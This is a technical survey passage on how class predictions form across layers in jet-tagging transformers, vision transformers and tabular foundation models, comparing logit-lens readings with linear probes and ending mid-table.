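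Rai and Ganguly trained a small version with four particle layers, vectors of 128 numbers and about 1.3 million parameters. They used 200,000 training jets, half of them from top quarks. The average ROC-AUC over five training runs was 0.979 on 50,000 test jets, compared with about 0.985 for the original full-size network. They then read the predictions of one of the five networks at every depth.

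At the class-attention blocks, they could apply the logit lens to the class token instead of the averaged particle vectors they used in earlier layers. They tested the lens on 10,000 jets and split the same jets into training and test sets for the linear probes. The third column below shows what the lens would score if one could choose the better sign at each depth.

| Hidden state | ROC-AUC, logit lens | ROC-AUC, logit lens with the better sign | ROC-AUC, linear probe |
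|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before any attention | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| Particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.971 |
| Particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Class-attention block 1 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class-attention block 2 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

On its own, the logit lens makes the decision look sudden. Its ROC-AUC moves up and down through the particle layers, drops to 0.111 at the last one, and then rises by 0.862 in a single block. The average scores change just as abruptly, from close to zero for both kinds of jet throughout the particle layers to about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for ordinary jets after the first class-attention block. These averages correspond to top-quark probabilities of 0.98 and 0.08.

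A ROC-AUC of 0.111 is much too far below 0.5 to be chance with 10,000 jets. At that depth, an ordinary jet outscores a top jet in 89% of pairs, so the head's own direction already separates the classes well, but with the wrong sign. Flipping the sign wherever the ROC-AUC is below 0.5 removes most of the zigzag, and the values then rise with depth except for a dip at layer 2.

Most of the remaining difference disappears with linear probes. A newly trained probe scores 0.971 after the first particle layer, and the score changes little after that. Across the first class-attention block, the lens score rises from 0.111 to 0.973, while the probe score goes from 0.977 to 0.976.

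### The change-of-basis explanation

Rai and Ganguly conclude that the apparent moment of decision is a change of basis, meaning a change in the directions along which the information is encoded. On their account, the particle layers have already encoded whether a jet came from a top quark, but in directions that the head does not decode correctly. The first class-attention block moves this information into the directions the head was trained to decode. The second block adds only 0.006 to the lens value.

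An example with two numbers shows how this produces such a pattern. Suppose the hidden state is (1, −0.1) for every top jet and (−1, 0.1) for every ordinary jet, and the head's score is the second number. Top jets then score −0.1 and ordinary jets 0.1, which are both close to zero, so entropy is almost 1 bit, and ROC-AUC is 0. If the next layer swaps the two numbers and reverses the sign of the old second one, the states become (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), and ROC-AUC jumps to 1. A probe that reads the first number would already have separated the jets perfectly at the earlier layer.

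The network's design makes this explanation plausible. The residual-stream argument for the logit lens does not apply to the particle layers, because the class-attention block multiplies the particles' vectors by learned matrices before they enter the class token's running sum. These matrices can rotate the vectors or reverse their signs, so training does little to align the particle layers' vectors with the head's directions. The argument does apply to a standard vision transformer, where the class token passes through every layer.

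The reversed sign doesn't require a special mechanism. A two-class head distinguishes the classes along a single direction, the difference between its two weight vectors. If the average states of the two kinds of jet differ along that direction, the difference can have either sign. Another training run could plausibly give a value near 0.9 at the fourth particle layer instead of 0.1.

### What the probes establish about the jet classifier

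At the fourth particle layer, a linear probe given only the average of the particles' vectors ranks jets almost as well as the whole network does. The particle layers therefore contain class information, which rules out the simplest interpretation of the lens curve, that the class-attention block computes all of it.

The task is easy for a linear classifier with suitable features, so the probe's performance at the first particle layer doesn't show that the network has made its decision by then. The probe already reaches 0.918 on the embedding, before the particles have exchanged any information. This is probably partly due to jet mass, which tends to be larger for top jets. Rai and Ganguly found that a linear probe on the embedding could account for 88% of the variation in mass, and they note that mass is nearly a sum of contributions from single particles.

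*The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (2019) compares methods on the same benchmark. One of them, a linear classifier that uses 995 fixed quantities calculated from each jet, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.980 without a neural network. A probe score of 0.97 therefore shows that a layer contains good features for the task, which a network can have well before its prediction settles.

ROC-AUC also compresses differences near its upper end. It rises only from 0.971 at the first particle layer to 0.979 at the final output, but the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from 2.9% to 2.1%, a reduction of more than a quarter. Differences of 0.001 or 0.002 between neighbouring probes mean little, because with 3,000 test jets each value has a standard error of about 0.003. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise than this because every layer is tested on the same jets.

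Physicists often care more about the few jets with the highest scores, because ordinary jets far outnumber top jets in real collisions. They therefore measure how many ordinary jets a classifier rejects for each one it accepts, at a threshold that keeps 30% of top jets. In the comparison of top taggers, a method with a ROC-AUC of 0.979 rejected 792, about twice as many as the 384 rejected by a method with a ROC-AUC of 0.980. Two layers whose probes have nearly equal ROC-AUC could differ as much on this measure.

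Other results from Rai and Ganguly show that the later particle layers contribute, even though the class probe levelled off much earlier. They trained probes to predict τ₃₂, a quantity physicists use to recognise jets with three cores. The share of the variation in τ₃₂ that a probe could explain rose from 0.34 in the embedding to 0.56 after the first particle layer and 0.66 after the fourth.

They also switched off attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, which are unrelated to the classification head. With only one of the 16 heads in the particle layers active, a head in the first layer, the network's ROC-AUC was 0.868. Later, with four heads active, adding one from the second layer raised it from 0.909 to 0.947. The final output therefore depends on layers where the probe's performance has little room left to improve. Those layers may prepare information for the class-attention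 block, in which case the change of format begins before the block where the lens shows it. The experiment can't settle this, because switching off heads also gives the remaining layers inputs unlike those in training.

Rai and Ganguly's term for the change of basis, "rotation", is also stronger than the evidence supports. A strict rotation preserves lengths and angles, while a class-attention block takes a weighted average over particles and then applies a non-linear network. Equal probe scores before and after the block show that the classes are about equally easy to separate at both points, but only an intervention on the direction the probe found could test whether the block carries that direction over.

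### Readable information that a network doesn't use

Another jet classifier, L-GATr, shows how large the gap can be between what can be read from a network's hidden state and what the network uses. It is one of five larger networks that Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) examined in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, all trained on the same benchmark, with three training runs of each. L-GATr has the symmetries of special relativity built in, and its hidden state consists of separate geometric parts, including plain numbers, vectors and oriented planes called bivectors.

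In L-GATr, a probe could predict the answer accurately from the bivectors, a part of the hidden state that the network hardly needs. At the last layer, a probe on quantities calculated from the bivectors alone reached a ROC-AUC of 0.966, although the network's output cannot depend on those bivectors because the output layer is designed to read only plain numbers. Earlier bivectors could still affect the output, so Agarwal and colleagues set them to zero at every layer, and the network's ROC-AUC fell by only 0.001. A version trained without bivectors performed as well as the original.

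The result doesn't contradict Rai and Ganguly's explanation, because their network has to get its class information from the particle layers. In *Do Jet Taggers Learn Physics?*, Tiourine (2026) took a step towards testing which signals a network uses, in a transformer trained on a different jet dataset. Tiourine used steering, which pushes hidden states along a chosen direction, and found that directions corresponding to physical concepts seem to exist.

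Results from larger networks only partly support the jet result. Agarwal and colleagues examined five, including a ten-layer Particle Transformer. Last-layer probes scored between 0.984 and 0.986, close to the networks' own 0.986 to 0.987, so the good linear readability recurs in other designs. But they didn't apply the logit lens, so their experiments don't show whether a sudden change of basis recurs. In three of the networks, including L-GATr, they compared the hidden states of different layers and found gradual change with no sharp reorganisation.

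The curve with the value of 0.111 comes from one training run of one small network on a two-class task. Having only two classes made the problem easier to notice, because ROC-AUC falls visibly below chance when the head reverses the classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a head that misreads an early layer could have an accuracy close to chance, with no sign that the layer contains class information.

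## How class predictions form inside vision transformers

A vision transformer's class token passes through every layer, unlike the jet classifier's, so the network's own head is more likely to decode it at intermediate depths. Vilas and colleagues brought the logit lens to vision transformers in 2023, applying the head to the class token and every image patch.

### Seven classifiers and their patches

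Vilas and colleagues compared seven variants of the vision transformer. For the six with ImageNet classes, they used ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which annotations outline the objects, and drew five random validation images per class. In every variant, more than half of the patches in the last layer predicted the image's correct class:

| Variant | Distinguishing feature | Patches that predict the correct class | Images with at least one such patch | Accuracy of the whole network |
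|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | pretraining on better labels | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | no class token; the head reads the average patch | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
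| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes instead of 1,000 | 90.35% | – | – |

Chance would be 0.1% with 1,000 classes and 1% with 100.

These rates are surprisingly high. Schaffer and colleagues point out that a standard vision transformer doesn't use the patches' final states, so the training loss doesn't act on them. The loss does affect the patches one layer earlier, because the class token collects information from them in the last layer. The final states probably still predict the class because each layer applies the same weights to the patches as to the class token.

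GAP is the only variant in the table whose head depends on the last layer's patches, yet it has the lowest patch rate. A likely reason is that the network is trained to get the right answer from the average of the patches, which doesn't require most patches to be right individually.

In all six ImageNet variants, the share of images with at least one patch that predicts the correct class is higher than the network's accuracy. For ViT-B/32, the difference is 13.87 percentage points and the network misclassifies 18.29% of images, so at least three quarters of the misclassified images must contain such a patch. Vilas and colleagues conclude that misclassified images retain information about the correct class. But the test is lenient, because a single correct patch is enough and a 224-pixel image has 49 patches in ViT-B/32 and 196 in ViT-B/16. One correct patch among many wrong ones is also of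 little use if the network has no way to pick it out.

### Class identifiability

To follow predictions through the layers, Vilas and colleagues introduced a score called class identifiability. It measures how highly the correct class ranks when the head reads a token:

$$r = 1 - \frac{m}{|C|}$$

Here m is the number of classes with a higher logit than the correct one, and |C| is the total number of classes. The score is 1 if the correct class comes first and close to 0 if it comes last. A random ranking gives about 0.5 on average.

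The mean score rose with depth in all seven variants, for both the class token and the patches, and the patch scores varied more. These curves show that the correct class moves up the ranking, but not when a prediction becomes usable, because the score is already 0.99 when ten of 1,000 classes still rank ahead of the correct one.

One layer can have higher mean identifiability than another but lower accuracy. If the correct class ranks eleventh out of 1,000 for every image, mean identifiability is 0.99 and accuracy is zero. If it ranks first for 90% of images and last for the rest, mean identifiability is 0.90 and accuracy is 90%. The score also depends on the number of classes, since eleventh place gives 0.99 among 1,000 classes but 0.90 among 100. The patch rates in the table avoid these problems because they count only scores of exactly 1, which mean the correct class ranked first.

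### How patches acquire class information

To investigate where the patches' predictions come from in ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set the attention weights between different patches to zero, so that no patch could take in information from another. The share of last-layer patches that predicted the correct class fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. When they cut the attention between the patches and the class token instead, the share didn't change. The patches' predictions therefore come from information exchanged among the patches, not from the class token.

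The first cut also gives every later layer inputs unlike those in training, so part of the drop may come from damage to the network rather than missing information. The second cut removes far fewer connections, so it is only a weak check on this.

Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines in ImageNet-S to compare patches that show the object with patches that show only its surroundings. Object patches reached high identifiability earlier and scored higher, but in the deeper layers the background patches also scored high. Background patches could get information about the class from the object patches through attention, or the surroundings could themselves be evidence for the class, as water is for a boat.

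To separate these explanations, the group removed either the background or the object patches from the input and read predictions from the remaining patches in the last layer. The share of object patches that predicted the correct class fell from 71.91% to 44.70% without the background, and the share of background patches fell from 56.24% to 38.68% without the object. Both explanations therefore seem to hold. More than a third of the background patches still predicted an object that was no longer in the input, so the network must have learned typical surroundings as part of each class. The 38.68% figure may be slightly too high, because a 32-pixel background patch at the edge of an object can contain part of the object.

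### When the object scores lower than the background

The advantage of object patches does not extend to all vision transformers. The study by Schaffer and colleagues, which found inverted maps in a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, covered 25 classifiers. In 19 of them, object patches outscored the background in more than two thirds of images. The share was between 97% and 99% for ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL. The two studies therefore agree on the types of network that both tested.

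In four of the other classifiers, the share was below 15%. Two of these were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, and the other two were small versions of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. The share was 1.4% for DeiT-S but 92.2% for the larger DeiT-B. The last two classifiers, both large versions of DINOv2, showed no clear tendency overall. In one of them, animals usually scored lower than their background one layer before the end, while photographs of other subjects showed no clear pattern.

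The maps also depend partly on chance. Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer networks on artificial images of a patch of patterned noise on a noisy background. Networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights sometimes ended up with opposite maps.

Object patches can predict the correct class even when the map is inverted. Vilas and colleagues ranked the classes within each patch, whereas Schaffer and colleagues compared one class's logit across patches. Suppose an object patch has logits of −5 for "cat" and −9 for "dog", and a background patch has −1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The background patch has the higher logit for "cat", but only the object patch ranks "cat" first. Networks with inverted maps could therefore still have high class identifiability.

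Other design choices also affect patch readings without much effect on accuracy. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) restricted most attention heads to a fixed field of view, such as everything to the right of a patch. Their best network was 81.3% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for the best network with a standard position encoding. They applied the frozen class head to every patch and used the predictions as a map of where each object was. On ImageNet-S, the maps from the restricted networks scored at least 22% better on the usual measure of overlap with the true outlines. Their explanation is that unrestricted attention in deep layers mixes the patches so thoroughly that a patch's state no longer describes its own location.

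*Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) replaced square patches with irregular regions that follow the contours in an image. The resulting model's class token predicted the correct class more often than DeiT's in early layers, but its image tokens did so less often in late layers. Class tokens and image tokens therefore need separate accuracy curves.

### What attention and feed-forward networks contribute

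Vilas and colleagues also asked how each layer's two updates, one from attention and one from the feed-forward network, promote the correct class. The feed-forward update can be written as a sum over its internal units:

$$M(x) = \sum_j g(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The vector $k_j$, called a key, determines which pattern in the hidden state x activates unit j. The function g is non-linear. When the unit is active, it adds the vector $v_j$, called a value, to the stream. Multiplying a value by the head's class weights shows which classes the unit promotes. In the eleventh of ViT-B/32's 12 layers, one unit mainly promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another promotes harvestman, spider web and three kinds of spider.

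Attention updates have a similar form, except that the strength of each value also depends on the other tokens and on how much attention they receive. Attention can therefore move class information between patches, which a feed-forward network can't do.

In late layers, the feed-forward networks contained values that matched single classes more closely than any values in the attention steps did. Attention promoted the correct class more weakly than the feed-forward networks did, but in more patches and starting in earlier layers.

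Late feed-forward networks also relied on fewer units at a time. Near the end of most variants, the top class for the whole feed-forward update was also the top class for one of its five most active units in 50% to 70% of cases. For attention, this happened in fewer than 30% of cases, so its predictions usually came from combining many values.

The feed-forward networks had the most influence on the stream's predictions in the second-to-last layer, and attention had the most in the last. This is because the class token can use what a feed-forward network adds to a patch only after a later attention step collects it, and the last attention step is in the final layer. In the GAP variant, whose head reads the patches directly, the feed-forward networks instead had the most influence in the last layer.

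Vilas and colleagues also measured how often an update had a higher logit for the correct class than its input did. For feed-forward networks, this share was below chance except near the end. The earlier ones may still have raised the correct class's logit, because an update is added to its input. If the input's logit is 5 and the update's is 1, the total rises to 6.

In every variant except GAP, the most active units in the late feed-forward networks promoted the correct class significantly more often when the model classified the image correctly. This link between the units and the model's performance is only a correlation.

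### Decoding a patch and knowing whether it matters

Vilas and colleagues compared the lens with linear probes in ViT-B/32, training the probes on ten images per class. The probes decoded the class better than the lens in some layers.

They then tested whether the probe scores reflected each patch's importance to the network's predictions. They ranked the patches by how well a probe could identify the class from them, then removed them one at a time and measured the network's accuracy after each removal. If the ranking reflects importance, removing the highest-ranked patches first should reduce accuracy much more than removing the lowest-ranked first. The probe scores did not significantly predict the effect of removing a patch.

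Their own method did much better. It reads the class token through the classification head at each layer and calculates how much the loss would fall if the class token paid slightly more attention to a given patch. Summing this over layers and attention heads gives the patch's importance. With this ranking, ViT-B/32 kept or improved its accuracy with up to 60% of its patches removed. The method performed about as well as an established one for explaining vision transformers. When the least important patches were removed first, accuracy averaged 83.63% over the removals, against 84.54% for the established method. When the most important were removed first, it averaged 41.28% against 39.29%, where lower is better.

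The experiment supports the claim that a patch can contain readable class information without mattering much to the network's decision. It is weaker evidence that the lens is better than a probe at finding the patches that matter, because the successful ranking used gradients through the network's attention and the probe ranking did not. A fairer test would rank the patches by their plain lens scores.

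### The layer of the first correct prediction

For a single image, one can also ask at which layer the head first ranks the correct class highest. If $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted class at layer ℓ and y is the correct one, this layer is

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_\ell = y\}$$

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* used this measure to study how a network adapts to damaged images. Six copies of a ViT-B/16 already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs were each trained further on 10,000 images with one of three levels of blur or one of three levels of noise. On new blurred images, the original network was 64.9% accurate, and the three copies trained on blur reached 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%, in order of increasing blur in training. Training on one kind of damage barely changed accuracy on the other.

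When applied to the class token at each layer, the head produced the correct class earlier in the adapted networks than in the original, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. All the networks gave the correct class about the same probability at the first layers, but in the middle-to-late layers, the networks trained on the most heavily damaged images gave it a higher probability than the others did.

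This average includes only images that a network classifies correctly at some layer, so it covers different images for different networks. The adapted networks classify more images correctly, and the additional ones are probably difficult images that they get right only in late layers. This would raise their average, so the shift on a fixed set of images may be larger than the measured one.

If the further training also changed the head, the shift could come from the new head decoding the middle layers better, rather than from changes in those layers. Applying the original head to the adapted network's hidden states, and the new head to the original network's, would show how much of the shift comes from the head.

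The first correct prediction also may not last. If five successive layers classify an image of a cat as "dog", "cat", "fox", "cat" and "cat", the prediction is first correct at the second layer but stable only from the fourth. When a prediction changes among a few plausible classes over many layers, it has several chances to be right by luck.

### The order in which the top classes settle

The layer from which the prediction no longer changes is known as the saturation layer. It needs no correct label, because it depends only on agreement with the network's final answer:

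$$\ell_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_{\ell'} = \hat{y}_L \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended this definition to the classes ranked second to fifth, to study what a transformer computes after its top prediction has settled. They applied the lens to the class token of a 24-layer ViT-L/16 that sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a different dataset with ten classes, and kept only those whose top class settled in the first 85% of the layers.

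The classes tended to settle in order of rank, with the top class first. To measure this tendency, Lioubashevski and colleagues compared pairs of top classes within each image. If C pairs settled in the right order and D pairs did not, with ties counted in D, the score is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.149, so about 57% of pairs in a typical image settled in order. Random shuffling almost never produced such a high average, so the tendency is too strong to be chance. However, the score was above zero for only 59% of images, so many don't follow the tendency.

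Lioubashevski and colleagues explain the order as a series of separate tasks, in which the network determines the top class, then the second, and so on. They trained a classifier to tell from a hidden state which of five tasks the network was performing, and it was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also took 200 pairs of images with the same final class, where the prediction for the first image settled at least five layers before the prediction for the second. They copied a hidden state from the network's run on the first image into the next layer of its run on the second. If the copied state came from the layer where the first image's prediction settled, or from a later one, the second image's prediction often settled immediately. This almost never happened with states from earlier layers.

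The classes may simply settle in order without any switch between tasks, because the highest values in a long list usually lie further apart than those below them. Suppose the top five logits are 9, 6, 5, 4.6 and 4.5. A late update that changes the difference between any two of them by at most 0.3 can swap the last two, but it can't change the order of the top three. If updates shrink towards the end of the network, the classes will therefore tend to settle in order. The copying experiment doesn't rule this out, because the copied state already favours the class that both images end up with. Lioubashevski and colleagues also found a weaker version of this ordering, with an average score of 0.082, in a language model with random weights, which can't have learned any tasks.

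### Recent results, layer by layer

A vision transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly directly tests gradual refinement. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) trained such networks on ImageNet. In the base size, a single layer applied 12 times reached 77.9% accuracy with 8.6 million parameters, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary network with 12 different layers and 86.6 million parameters. The gap was smaller in the large size (80.5% against 80.8%) and much larger in the small size (68.1% against 78.2%). This suggests that in a wide enough network, one repeated layer can do most of what different layers do. Measurements after every repetition showed that attention located the object best at an earlier repetition than the one where classification accuracy peaked.

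Some networks learn without class labels, so they start without a class head. DINOv2 learns from images alone, MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and CLIP learns to match images with captions. Researchers can train a linear head for DINOv2. With CLIP, they can compare an image with text such as "a photo of a cat", using text vectors in place of class weights.

In CLIP and similar models, reading individual patches this way gives misleading maps. Schaffer and colleagues tested 41 such models, and in every one, the object patches usually matched the object's name less well than the background patches did. In the 12-layer CLIP model they examined layer by layer, there was little difference between object and background in the early layers, but the background matched the name increasingly better than the object in later layers.

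Linear probes can extract usable class information well before the end of a vision transformer. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared versions of CLIP, DINO and MAE with about a billion parameters each. They trained a probe at every layer on photographs and rescaled its accuracy so that chance was 0 and perfect performance was 1. The score rose steeply from about 40% of the way through CLIP and was high by 60% to 70% of the way through DINO and MAE.

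They also trained probes on photographs and tested them on pictures of the written class names, and vice versa. In CLIP, accuracy rose noticeably only in the last 10% of the network's depth, and in the other two models it stayed near chance. CLIP can therefore separate photographs of different objects long before it represents an object and its written name in a similar way.

A probe's accuracy depends on which token it reads as well as which layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that in a CLIP ViT-L/14, linear probes on the class token did worse in the middle layers than probes on ordinary patches, and overtook them only in the final layers. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) found a larger gap on a dataset of 200 bird species. At the third layer of DINOv2, a class-token probe was 6.87% accurate, while a probe that learned how to combine the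 patches reached 33.62%. The second probe is more powerful, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the probes. But a low score for the class token at an early layer may only mean that it hasn't yet collected information that the patches already contain.

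## When predictions become usable in tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model gets new classes with every table, whereas a vision transformer sorts every image into the same set of classes. The first output of the tabular model's head may stand for "healthy" in one table and "bankrupt" in the next, so the model has to infer from the support rows which output each query row belongs to. Balef and colleagues measured how many layers this takes in six models. After only a few layers, layer-specific decoders could rank the query rows well, but the models' own heads could not do so until later.

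### Six models on 49 tables

The main experiments used 49 tables with two classes each. Fifteen came from TabArena and have between 748 and 10,000 rows, on subjects such as bankruptcy and customer churn. The other 34 came from PMLBmini, a collection of small tables with 32 to 500 rows. Balef and colleagues averaged the ROC-AUC over repeated splits of each table into support and query rows. They turned off ensembling, the common practice of averaging a model's predictions over several altered copies of a table.

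With layer-specific decoders, ROC-AUC rose abruptly in the early layers of every model and then stayed high. Predictions through the original head became good later and were less reliable on the way. The models also differed from one another:

| Model | Main layers | Parameters | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, version 1 | 12 | 25.8 million | repeating certain layers slightly improved the result |
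| TabPFN, version 2 | 12 | 7.2 million | the classes moved apart suddenly at layer 5; the head kept improving after the decoders had levelled off |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 24 | 10.7 million | the decoders kept improving slightly after the first jump; the head caught up late |
| TabICL | 12, after a six-layer encoder | 27.1 million | skipping an early layer did less harm than in most models |
| LimiX-2M | 12 | 2.4 million | the classes were already far apart in the early layers |
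| LimiX-16M | 12 | 16.5 million | the result depended heavily on the first few layers |

A further experiment by Balef and colleagues suggests why the heads lag behind. They trained linear probes at one layer and tested them at others. Probes from early layers worked better at later layers than probes from late layers worked at earlier ones, so later layers seem to keep the class information they receive and add to it. The original head was trained on the last layer's output, so applying it to an early layer means transferring in the harder direction.

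The decoders learned from synthetic tables with at most 30 features and 1,024 rows, while some of the real tables have more than 80 features and thousands of rows. This mismatch makes good early scores more convincing, but it also means that a low score could come from the decoder's training. Using TabICL's generator may also have favoured TabICL over the other models. Balef and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mostly at average performance, without ensembling, on only two collections of tables. An average that stays flat across the later layers can hide tables on which those layers still help. Six more tables with more than two classes gave similar results. Küken and colleagues and later *SwiftPFN* used such early predictions to save computation.

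### Good rankings before good decisions

The original head also improves in two steps. From the middle layers on, its ROC-AUC matches that of the layer-specific decoders, but its balanced accuracy stays well below theirs and jumps only near the final layer. In the middle layers, its scores rank the query rows nearly correctly, but too many fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Balef and colleagues describe the middle-layer predictions as poorly calibrated. This could happen if the head uses only part of the evidence. Suppose 5% of the companies in a table go bankrupt. If nothing else is known about a company, its score (log-odds) is about −3. If the strongest warning signs in its accounts add 4, its score is 1 and its probability of bankruptcy is 0.73. If the head uses only half of this evidence at a middle layer, the score is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The companies are still in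 the same order, so the ROC-AUC hasn't changed, but none reaches a probability of 0.5, so all are predicted to be solvent and balanced accuracy is 50%.

This interpretation would fit the residual-stream account, in which an early prediction is a partial sum of the final one. A constant shift in all the scores would produce the same delay. In either case, a better threshold would make the middle-layer decisions as good as the rankings without more layers. The published curves are consistent with both explanations.

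Entropy differs in a similar way between the layer-specific decoders and the original head. It falls steeply in the early layers with the decoders, but moves irregularly from layer to layer with the original head, where it often keeps changing after the ROC-AUC has settled.

### The same delay in regression

In regression, the model predicts a number instead of a class. Balef and colleagues used six TabArena tables to test the four models that support regression, with new decoders trained on synthetic regression tables. They measured Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values, and the root mean squared error, which depends on how far off each prediction is.

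Rank correlation levelled off while the error continued to fall in the final layers. This can happen when predictions are in the right order but too close together. For example, if the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the predictions are 14, 18 and 22, the rank correlation is 1 but the root mean squared error is 5.3. A later layer could remove all of this error by stretching the predictions, without changing their order.

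This is the regression counterpart of the delay between ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy. Class imbalance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, because regression has no classes or decision threshold. The regression result covers only six tables, so it is weaker evidence than the classification result.

### Layer-by-layer figures for TabPFN-3

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, made a similar comparison for TabPFN-3, whose head compares query rows with support rows. For each layer, they applied the original head to that layer's query and support states, and also trained a linear probe on half of each table's query rows. The results below are averages over 72 classification tables. Log loss penalises low probabilities for the correct class, so lower values are better.

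| After layer | Accuracy, original head | Accuracy, linear probe | Log loss, original head | Log loss, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.4% | 82.2% | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| 6 | 83.1% | 83.2% | 0.434 | 0.464 |
| 9 | 84.5% | 83.1% | 0.409 | 0.460 |
| 14 | 84.8% | 84.7% | 0.408 | 0.409 |
| 18 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 0.396 | 0.421 |
| 22 | 86.8% | 84.2% | 0.348 | 0.446 |
| 24 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 0.284 | 0.466 |

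In this model, the original head is only 1.8 percentage points behind the probe after three layers and matches it after six, so the long delay in the older models is not a general property of tabular transformers. The new head may explain the difference because it compares rows, and two rows can be similar in an early layer's format even if that format differs from the last layer's. A head with fixed directions for each class cannot adapt to a different format in this way.

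The head can use all the support rows, while the probe has to learn 512 weights per class from half the query rows, which are scarce in small tables. The head's later lead over the probe therefore doesn't mean it extracts information the probe couldn't extract in principle.

The last ten layers improve the head's probabilities more than its predicted classes. Between layers 14 and 24, log loss falls by 30% and accuracy rises by 2.6 points. More than half of the drop in log loss comes in the last two layers, where accuracy rises by only 0.6 points. This fits the late improvement in balanced accuracy and squared error that Balef and colleagues found.

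Probes can also read some additional class information from deeper layers. Probe accuracy rises by 3.4 points between layers 3 and 24 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.8). Gong and colleagues repeated the test with small non-linear probes on TabPFN-3, TabICL and its successor TabICLv2. Probes on the last third of the layers scored 2 to 3 points higher on average than probes on the first third, but only 59% to 66% of the tables showed a gain.

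### A probe that fails until layer 10

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the early readings. They probed version 2 of TabPFN on 49 tables and found that accuracy stayed close to chance through most of the network, then jumped from 47% to 78% at the tenth of the 12 layers.

The results probably differ because the probes were trained on different rows. Biloš and colleagues trained their probes on support rows and tested them on query rows. Such a probe can learn to copy the given labels and then fail on query rows, which is why Balef and colleagues trained theirs on query rows. If so, the jump marks the layer where query rows begin to store their predicted labels in the same format that support rows use for given labels, not the first layer with usable class information.

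Attention at the tenth layer supports this reading. Each query row there attends mostly to a handful of support rows, and an attention-weighted vote among those rows' labels closely tracks the model's predictions. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at this layer uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the accuracy of always choosing the largest class. Uniform attention gives every query row the same mixture of labels, so it adds misleading information as well as removing useful information.

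Predictions became usable much earlier in TabICLv2. After its encoder and first main layer, a simple classifier that looks up the most similar support rows was 82.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the whole model. An encoder that prepares the rows well seems to make predictions usable at earlier layers, as it did in TabICL and LimiX-2M.

### An arithmetic test

Synthetic tables offer a cleaner test because the researcher knows the formula behind the answers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) tested version 2 of TabPFN on regression tables based on formulas such as z = αx + βy and z = a + b·c. A linear probe recovered z with high accuracy from layer 5, but the model's original head approached the right answer only around layer 8.

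They interpret the gap as inefficiency, since the model seems to have the answer several layers before it can output it. But for the simpler formula, the probe may have calculated the answer itself. It read the state of the token that ends up holding the answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that this token already contains copies of the inputs at about the same depth. If α and β are fixed, a linear probe that can read x and y can calculate αx + βy. Its success would then show when the inputs reach the token, and the network might compute the sum later.

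The formula with a product is a stronger test because a linear probe can't multiply, although it can do the final addition once the product is available. In a related task, z = a·b + c, Gupta and colleagues found that the product a·b was easiest to recover in the middle layers and became harder to recover towards the end. This suggests that the network computes the product before the sum.

The coefficients α and β were harder to read. Probes failed when the training data combined hidden states from separate tables, each with its own coefficients. They worked when all the coefficient pairs were in one large table, with an extra column identifying the pair, but these probes may only detect which pair a row belongs to. A model can therefore represent the same kind of quantity in different formats for different tables. Even so, the layer-specific decoders of Balef and colleagues work on tables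 that were not in their training data.

The layer numbers from the arithmetic test are unlikely to hold for other tasks. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* tested TabPFN 2.5 on two synthetic regression datasets and found that the layer where the most influential attention head affected the output most changed with the complexity of the task. Real tables also contain noise, missing values and irrelevant columns. But the general order agrees with the results on real tables, where a trained reader can also recover the answer at an earlier layer than the model's output head can.

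### Four proposed stages

Balef and colleagues divide the computation into four stages, adapted from an earlier account of language models:

| Stage | Proposed function | Sign in the layer-by-layer curves |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mapping | converts the encoder's output into a form that later layers can use | the layer-specific decoders still perform poorly |
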